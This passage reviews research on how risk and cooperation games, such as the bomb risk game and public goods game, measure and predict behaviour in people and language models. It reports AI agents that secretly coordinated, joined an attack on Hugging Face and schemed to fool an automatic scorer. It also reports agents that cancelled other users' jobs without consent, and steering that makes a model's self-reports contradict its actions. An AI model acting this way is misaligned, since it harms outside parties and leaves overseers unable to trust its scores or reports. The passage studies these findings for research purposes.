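Some of the disagreement comes from how each test converts choices into exponents. Crosetto and Filippin simulated 100,000 players with an average exponent of 0.8 and had them take all four tests. When 10% of the players chose at random, the bomb game's average estimate rose to 1.12, while the estimate from the five lotteries fell to 0.69. A random player who opens 90 boxes gets an exponent of 9, which pulls the bomb game's average up, but the five-lottery test can't record any exponent above 1. The median in the bomb game stayed at 0.82, so it is the safer summary, including for models. Most answers from the 2023 version of GPT-4 were close to risk-neutral,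 but its occasional answers of 99 boxes would push its average exponent above 13.

The simulation doesn't explain why real people were so cautious with the five lotteries. Nearly 14% of them took the certain €4, but none of the simulated players with merely noisy preferences did. Crosetto and Filippin suggest that loss aversion contributed to this caution, because this test, unlike the bomb game, offers a guaranteed sum.

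In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan had the same 198 students in Innsbruck take every test, so their results show whether people who are cautious on one are also cautious on the others. The bomb game's rank correlation was 0.37 with the ten lottery pairs, 0.34 with a choice among six lotteries, and 0.22 with a test in which people chose between a lottery and various certain sums. These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly lower range. All three correlations are clearly above zero, but even the highest means that one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

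Holzmeister and Stefan also checked whether a single exponent could explain a person's choices in each pair of tests. It could in 2.8 of the six pairs on average, compared with 1.3 for simulated players who chose at random. The students also rated how risky each of their choices was, and on average they gave higher ratings in the tests where they had taken more risk. So they may have known that they were taking different risks in different situations, and may have wanted to, without seeing this as inconsistent.

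Other large studies reviewed by Holzmeister and Stefan found much the same. In 2017, Pedroni and colleagues compared six tests and found substantial disagreement between them, even after allowing for measurement error and people's skill with numbers. The same year, Frey and colleagues found that a general factor explained a good deal of the variation in questionnaire answers but much less of the variation in behavioural tests.

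How willing people say they are to take risks is a poor predictor of their choices in the bomb game in particular. In the main version of Crosetto and Filippin's original experiment, these self-ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in the number of boxes collected.

### How well the bomb game agrees with itself

If people's choices in the bomb game vary widely from round to round, their results can't closely match their results on other tests. Crosetto and Filippin report that when 30 people played the game five times, their choices in different rounds had an average correlation of only about 0.35, with individual pairs of rounds ranging from about 0.01 to 0.6.

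Noise of this size limits how well two tests can agree. If the true correlation between two attitudes is c, and the tests' correlations with their own repeats are a and b, the expected correlation between single scores is

c × √(a × b).

With a and b both at 0.35, two tests of exactly the same attitude would correlate at only 0.35, which is about what Holzmeister and Stefan found. Their results could therefore reflect a single attitude that each test measures badly. However, the estimate of 0.35 comes from a small group, and the findings of Pedroni and colleagues suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation.

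Averaging repeated choices reduces the noise. If single choices correlate at a, the reliability of an average of n choices is

n × a / (1 + (n − 1) × a).

When a is 0.35, this gives 0.73 for five choices and 0.98 for a hundred. Models usually answer many times while people usually answer once, so models could look much more consistent across tests simply because their scores contain less noise.

### Six models as pilots, nurses and investors

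None of the studies of models in the rest of this section used the bomb game. The one that comes closest to testing for a general attitude is *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, which gave six models and 100 people three tasks:

- In the drone task, the player steers a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rates how dangerous the flight was.
- In the triage task, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs, rates the danger to the patient and assigns one of five levels of urgency.
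- In the investment task, the player sees the price histories of three assets, rates the risk in the market and divides money among the assets.

The danger ratings, which run from 0 to 100, are there to separate two reasons for a bold choice. A model might assign a patient a low urgency because it thinks the patient is safe, or because it accepts more danger. The researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest, and estimated the average decision E(x) at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's risk attitude is the average of that curve:

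A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

Of two models that rate the same patients as equally endangered, the one that assigns less urgent levels gets the higher score.

The next table shows each model's consistency within tasks, averaged over the three tasks, and its rank in each task. The second column gives the standard deviation of a model's danger ratings in identical situations, as a percentage of their mean. The third gives the share of trials in which the model made its most common decision for a given level of perceived danger. Rank 1 is the most cautious.

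| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Same decision at similar danger | Drone rank | Triage rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

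Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent model and Grok 4 the least. Qwen3-Max's decisions were very steady, but its danger ratings varied a lot in the drone task.

The six models ranked identically in the triage and investment tasks. If the rankings were unrelated, an exact match would have a 1 in 720 chance, so this is good evidence that something carries over between two very different settings. Grok 4 was the exception in the drone task, moving from most cautious to boldest.

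The paper's headline figure for agreement across all three tasks is a Kendall's W of 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1 (perfect agreement), but it excludes Grok 4, the one model that broke the pattern. With all six models, the published ranks give a W of 0.62, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The headline figure therefore makes the pattern look more general than it was.

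The drone task may also be a poor measure of caution. It counts up and down moves during wind as cautious and forward moves as bold, but the prompt describes wind pushing the drone horizontally. Moving up or down can't undo that push and may instead be a way around a wall. The danger rating comes after the flight, so a model that has crashed several times may rate the same route as more dangerous. Grok 4's reversal could therefore reflect how it navigates more than how it treats risk.

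The models' attitudes to risk clustered in a narrow band near the middle of the human range, so models several ranks apart may behave only slightly differently. Even if the models ranked in the same order on every test, a model could still take more risk on some tests than on others.

### The card task and the balloon task

Two well-known tests resemble the bomb game in that the player decides how long to keep collecting rewards. In the Columbia Card Task, the player turns over face-down cards. Most add points, but a few are loss cards, which end the round and take points away. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds to the player's provisional winnings, which disappear if the balloon bursts.

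Choices in the card task also depend on loss aversion, because players can lose points instead of just failing to win any. Players are told the exact odds in the bomb game but usually not in the balloon task, so a cautious choice in the balloon task may reflect a pessimistic guess about the chance of a burst.

If a balloon bursts as soon as the player pumps it too far, the experimenter also can't see how many more pumps the player intended. When Crosetto and Filippin had the bomb go off as soon as a player collected its box, about a fifth of the players hit it, at box 62.

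In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used both tasks to test whether what a model reports about its risk-taking matches what it does. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. For the self-reports, they used a general personality questionnaire and another that asks directly about risky activities. They read the models' answers from the probabilities the models gave to the possible replies to a single decision, so a burst couldn't cut a choice short.

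The researchers then steered the models, as Zhang and colleagues did to change how much a model gives away. They built the steering directions from three kinds of material. They counted a result as a change if it moved the intended way by more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random steering directions. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met this threshold.

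| Source of the direction | Behaviour changed | Self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a matching personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Making a model describe itself as a thrill-seeker did not make it turn over more cards, and its self-description barely changed when it was made to turn over more. Only the task instructions affected both, and most of their effect on behaviour came from wording about quantity, such as an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible. When the researchers removed the part of the direction linked to such wording, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained.

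Directions also transferred poorly between the two behavioural tasks. A direction built from a model's choices in the card or balloon task kept only about 7% of its effect in the other. If one internal attitude controlled how far a model went in both tasks, the direction should have carried over much better. This may be the study's most important result for the bomb game, because the card and balloon tasks are at least as similar to each other as either is to the bomb game.

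In a final experiment, the researchers combined a direction B that changed behaviour with a direction S that changed self-reports:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS,

rescaled to a standard length. The weight β ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either 1 or −1. With s at 1, behaviour and self-report moved the same way in 91% of cases. With s at −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. A model steered like this can report that it is careful while taking more risk.

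These experiments show that steering can change a model's questionnaire answers and its choices in the bomb game separately. They don't show that the two are unrelated in an unsteered model, and much larger models could differ. Still, a questionnaire is a weak substitute for the bomb game, both for these models and for people.

The finding about quantity also reveals a weakness in the bomb game, because a model that generally tends to pick larger numbers would appear to be taking more risks. Asking how many boxes the model wants to leave closed would help to separate this tendency from risk-taking.

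### Choices between gambles

Reasoning training makes a large difference in tests with stated odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles in many versions. They changed the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and asked for no explanation, a short one or a mathematical one. They stated the odds in some versions and showed past results in others, such as a list of 20 payoffs.

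The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and swapping the order of the options often changed their choices. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

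Showing past results instead of odds greatly changed the conversational models' choices but had much less effect on the leading reasoning models. Some of the change may come from chance variation in the histories. A gamble with a 70% chance of winning could easily show 15 wins in 20 trials, which looks like 75%. Many models did come closer to the best average payoff when the history had 100 results instead of 20.

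Asking for a short explanation brought most models closer to the best average payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often undid some of the improvement. Training had a clearer effect. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model.

The study used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to show where people don't pick the option with the highest average payoff, so the exact correlations may not apply elsewhere. The split still suggests that a reasoning model that calculates the average payoff should look risk-neutral in the bomb game and on every other test with stated odds. The tests would agree perfectly, but only because the model does the same arithmetic each time. The same model could still be cautious in triage or investment, where no simple formula gives the answer. That may be why reasoning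 models can look almost identical in one study and keep a stable order in another.

### When a cautious answer is only a familiar one

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested whether cautious answers hold up when the rules change. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payoff is

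½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, yet people typically offer only a small amount to play.

Most of the 28 models also made small offers, with a median of $10 at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average payoff $21, and 26 of the 28 models offered that amount or close to it. Many models were therefore willing to pay more for the limited game than for the original, which no attitude to risk can justify, because the limited game never pays more and sometimes pays less.

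The risk exponent shows how large the inconsistency is. A player who values x dollars at x^r values the original game at

Σ (½)ⁿ × (2ⁿ)^r,

summed over every possible number of tosses n. If we treat a $10 offer as the certain sum that the player finds equally good, r is about 0.78. The same player should offer about $9.50 for the limited game, and should open 44 boxes in the bomb game. A model that offers $10 and then $21 has no single exponent from which to predict its number of boxes.

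The models more likely reproduced the low offers that people make in the famous version and calculated the answer in the unfamiliar one. Asking them to answer as a human decision maker often lowered their offers but didn't change most of these patterns. Running the bomb game with two bombs would be a similar check.

### Taking risks for someone else

A model that works as an adviser or agent usually takes risks with other people's money or safety. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) repeated an experiment by Charness and Jackson to see whether GPT-4o-mini takes more or less risk when its choice also affects a partner.

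The experiment uses the stag hunt, in which two players each choose stag or hare. Hare always pays 8. Stag pays 9 if the other player also chooses it and 1 if not. A risk-neutral player should choose stag only if the other player's chance of choosing it is above 7/8, because at 7/8 stag's expected payoff is 9 × 7/8 + 1 × 1/8 = 8, the same as hare's. The model played another copy of itself for 15 rounds, either for itself or on behalf of a pair.

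| Player and wording | Chose stag for itself | Chose stag for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | about 61% | about 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with "Option A" and "Option B" | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it is a man | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it is a woman | 63% | 18% |

People became more cautious when responsible for a partner, whereas GPT-4o-mini took more risks. The model almost never made the risky choice when the words "stag" and "hare" were replaced, and giving it a gender reversed the effect of responsibility. Its 61% match with people therefore seems to be a coincidence produced by the wording, which may have led it to reproduce what textbooks say about the stag hunt.

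The stag hunt measures trust as well as risk, because the right choice depends on what the other player will do. The model chose stag more often against a random player that favoured stag. The 15,000 decisions behind each main result come from only 500 sessions, in which the two copies tended to settle on one option and stay with it. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 15,000 independent decisions would be.

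The bomb game would measure risk-taking separately from trust. A researcher could tell the model that another person will receive the winnings, then compare how many boxes it opens for that person with how many it opens for itself.

### Reading a bomb game score

A model's bomb game score can't yet be treated as a general trait. Wang and colleagues gave four models both the bomb game and an investment task, but they scored the investments for consistency, not caution. A study still needs to give the same models the bomb game and several other risk tests, and check whether one exponent can predict the results.

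The next table gives the predictions of the utility formula x^r for the test in which players divide €4 between a safe account and a risky investment, and for the original St. Petersburg game.

| Boxes opened | Risk exponent | Share invested | Offer to play the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.16 | 20% | $4.40 |
| 35 | 0.54 | 36% | $6.10 |
| 44 | 0.79 | 69% | $10.30 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | No limit |

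If the bomb game agrees with an investment task, GPT-4o, which opened about 14 boxes on average in 2024, should invest roughly a fifth of its money. If it invested everything instead, its caution would be specific to the bomb game or to the prompt.

Such a study would need many models, because with only six, researchers could distinguish only near-perfect agreement between two tests from chance. If the tests agree as weakly for models as they do for people, with a correlation of about 0.35, researchers would need around 60 models to have a good chance of detecting the agreement. Different versions of one model wouldn't fully count as separate subjects, because they share much of their training.

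## Whether the games predict conduct in real tasks

People's choices in laboratory games only weakly predict their behaviour in another situation, unless the game closely resembles that situation. There is much less evidence about language models. One study has scored the same models on games and on team projects, and a few others describe how models share work and resources in realistic settings.

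### Laboratory giving and everyday generosity

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, brought 363 people to a London laboratory on three days of the same week. On the second day, the participants played seven games, including a four-player public goods game in which each player had £10 and the marginal return was the usual 0.5. On the third day, they left with £30 in cash, and outside an assistant made one of five staged requests to each of them: help with some boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

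Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside the laboratory, one involving the trust game, was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. The same people were fairly consistent inside the laboratory, where 32 of 48 correlations between different game decisions were significant. People can evidently behave consistently across several games without behaving the same way elsewhere.

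The experiment could easily have missed a weak link because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. Even with all of them included, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be statistically significant. Of the 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez discuss, seven found a link, five found none and 14 had mixed results. The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.14, so a game decision accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside the game.

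Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) argue in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that the games predict so little because they leave out context. They had students play one or two of four versions of the dictator game. A few days later, a charity collector approached the same students on campus.

| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
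| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Earn €5 first, then share it with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector with a bucket | 0.65 |

Earning the money made by far the largest difference. The last version may predict donations well only because it is almost the same act as donating. The extra realism also didn't help predict which students would look at information about volunteering. Either way, a test needs to resemble the conduct it is supposed to predict, and a language model choosing how to spend an imaginary $20 hasn't earned the money or met anyone who needs it.

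People's choices in the bomb risk game barely match their own ratings of how willing they are to take risks, and different risk tests agree only weakly with each other, so there is little reason to expect the number of boxes a person collects to predict how they invest or drive.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a file editor. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

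The instructions set two conflicting goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. Treating only 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

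Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap in one realistic task therefore did not predict its gap in the other, which makes it harder to believe that an abstract game could predict both.

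Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a job to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 3.9 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

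The 84% figure may be too high. Another Claude model recorded the three behaviours from the transcripts knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced what it found. The researchers also didn't control which runs included testing. An intervention provides better evidence. When the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, the sepsis score rose by 26.4 points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 31.8 points.

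Testing the whole program resembles contributing to a public good, because everyone benefits if one agent does it and each agent can leave it to someone else. But a free rider in the public goods game keeps its money, while the agents all had the same goal and no payoffs of their own to keep by skipping the test. They may have kept to the part of the program they had been assigned, which is often what a user wants. A model could contribute all $20 in the game and still not test the program because nobody had asked it to.

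Discussion more than doubled people's contributions in one early public goods experiment, but neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap here.

### Separate agents drawing on one budget

The agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had more reason to compete, because each acted for a different user. The study compares teams of these agents with a single coordinating agent that acts for all users, in 77 scenarios across four settings and with up to five models.

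The table shows results for two Claude models. In the first two settings, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. In the clinic, it is the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
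| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share machines before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and bookings. The coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, a smaller share of the agents ever did anything. With Sonnet 5 the share dropped from 66% to 10%, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it dropped from 82% to 25%. This inactivity resembles free riding, except that an inactive agent gains nothing by holding back, because it also fails to get its own user's jobs done. People in the public goods experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas did not give less in larger groups, and at the lower return they gave more.

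Some conduct that looks selfish was associated with better results for the group. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because stopping or shrinking jobs freed the budget for more valuable work. Taking from the others in a public goods game can't help the group in this way.

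In the clinic, the Claude agents often failed because they were too accommodating. When Sonnet 5's team missed an urgent patient's deadline, its agents had often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead of displacing a routine appointment. An agent that pushed harder for its own patient would have done better. Three added instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without those instructions. The models could do the job and did not lack a general willingness to share.

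Communication had mixed effects. Paliskara and colleagues found that a message channel raised Opus 5's score from 7% to 30% when agents shared a computing budget. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without the channel (81.0%) than with it (69.5%).

### Agents that gave up their own runs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents agents that also accepted private losses for a group. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the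 automatic scorer.

Some of these agents ran what METR calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent tried something that could ruin its own chance of finishing its task so that the others could learn from the result. Some crashed or ended their own runs this way while supplying useful information. METR concludes that the group's progress often depended on such experiments.

A self-risking experiment has the same basic structure as a contribution in the public goods game: an agent gives something up and the group shares the benefit. However, the agents sometimes gave up almost nothing. Some believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and according to one recruiting message, there was "NO scoring value loss" in taking part. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing loses very little by giving up its run, like a player contributing from an almost empty endowment.

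Other agents also acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little of their budget left and pressing them to volunteer. METR describes these cases but doesn't give the share of agents that refused, so we can't calculate a contribution rate from them. Even a high rate wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because the group these agents helped was trying to cheat and was attacking an outside company.

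Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible explanations for the agents' behavior in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The agents may have given in to persuasion because developers train models to be agreeable, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. A public goods game could help test the first explanation. Other players could urge a model to contribute at a marginal return of 0.2, where each contribution reduces the total earnings of a group of four. If the model understood the rules and gave more when urged, it would be complying with the other players rather than trying to raise the group's earnings.

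### People who know that others may use AI

AI can also change how people cooperate. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had paid participants from a German subject pool play a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Participants in the two main conditions were not allowed to use AI. The 81 participants in one condition knew that this rule applied to everyone, while the 80 in the other knew that some of the others might use AI.

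Average contributions were 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. The paper's figure of 29% is the same difference divided by the lower average. The evidence is fairly weak, since the p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test for a decrease and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test.

It isn't clear why people gave less. They didn't expect significantly lower contributions from the others (7.28 tokens compared with 7.79), but they thought the others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Some may have resented others being allowed a tool they couldn't use themselves, and the experiment doesn't separate that resentment from a reaction to AI.

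In contrast, *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in groups that mix people and AI. The two findings may be compatible, because Atella-Suri and Kube's participants played only once and had no earlier behaviour to observe.

The fall in contributions measures people's response to the possibility of AI use, not how cooperative any model is. Atella-Suri and Kube separately asked two chatbots for advice on the game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 replies. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and all 20 tokens in 54. Advising people is a real task for chatbots, and here the advice depended heavily on which chatbot was asked. But a model's advice to a player who wants to earn money may differ from what it would contribute itself.

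### Scoring the same models on games and on work

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, come closest to directly testing whether the games predict conduct in real tasks. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, including a version of the public goods game. Teams of agents running on the same models then analysed scientific data and wrote reports under a shared budget. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers and could score each report's accuracy.

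The models' behaviour in the games predicted the quality of their reports, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as general ability. However, the results that Kumar and colleagues highlight come from games other than the public goods and bomb risk games. In one of these, the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10. A player who drops to 9 saves one point of effort but loses two points of reward, so nobody gains by doing less than the others. Models that chose higher effort in this game wrote more accurate reports.

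This makes sense if the science teams, like those of Srinivasan and colleagues, needed coordination more than generosity. One careless section makes a report worse for the whole team, and the agent that wrote it gains nothing. The public goods game may be a better guide to tasks in which an agent can profit at the others' expense. The largest model Kumar and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, so their results may also not extend to leading commercial systems.

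No published study appears to have compared models' choices in the bomb game with their conduct in real tasks. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models choices between a certain payoff and an even-odds gamble, some abstract and some set in realistic stories. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly the same calculation in almost every story, and even legal constraints had little effect on its choices. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its choices depended more on the setting. However, the gambles had stated odds, which real tasks rarely have. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that these answers may not predict risky conduct by agents, such as cheating on a task or evading oversight.

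A study that filled this gap would need tasks in which an agent gives up something of its own to cooperate and forgoes possible rewards by being cautious. For cooperation, agents could share a computing budget, and the researchers could measure how much each one gives up when another user's job is more valuable. For risk, an agent could choose how long to keep working before it saves, knowing that each further step increases its reward but might erase everything. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* recommends testing one property at a time in many different scenarios, and separately testing how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. It argues that this gives more robust results without making each task much more complex.

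The number of models needed to detect a correlation between the game and the task depends on how closely the two resemble each other. If the correlation were 0.14, the average for people, researchers would need about 400 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.65, the correlation for the most realistic dictator game, 16 would be enough. Researchers could also study a single model by changing its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues have steered a model towards larger contributions in the public goods game, and researchers could test whether the same steering makes it give up more of a shared computing budget.
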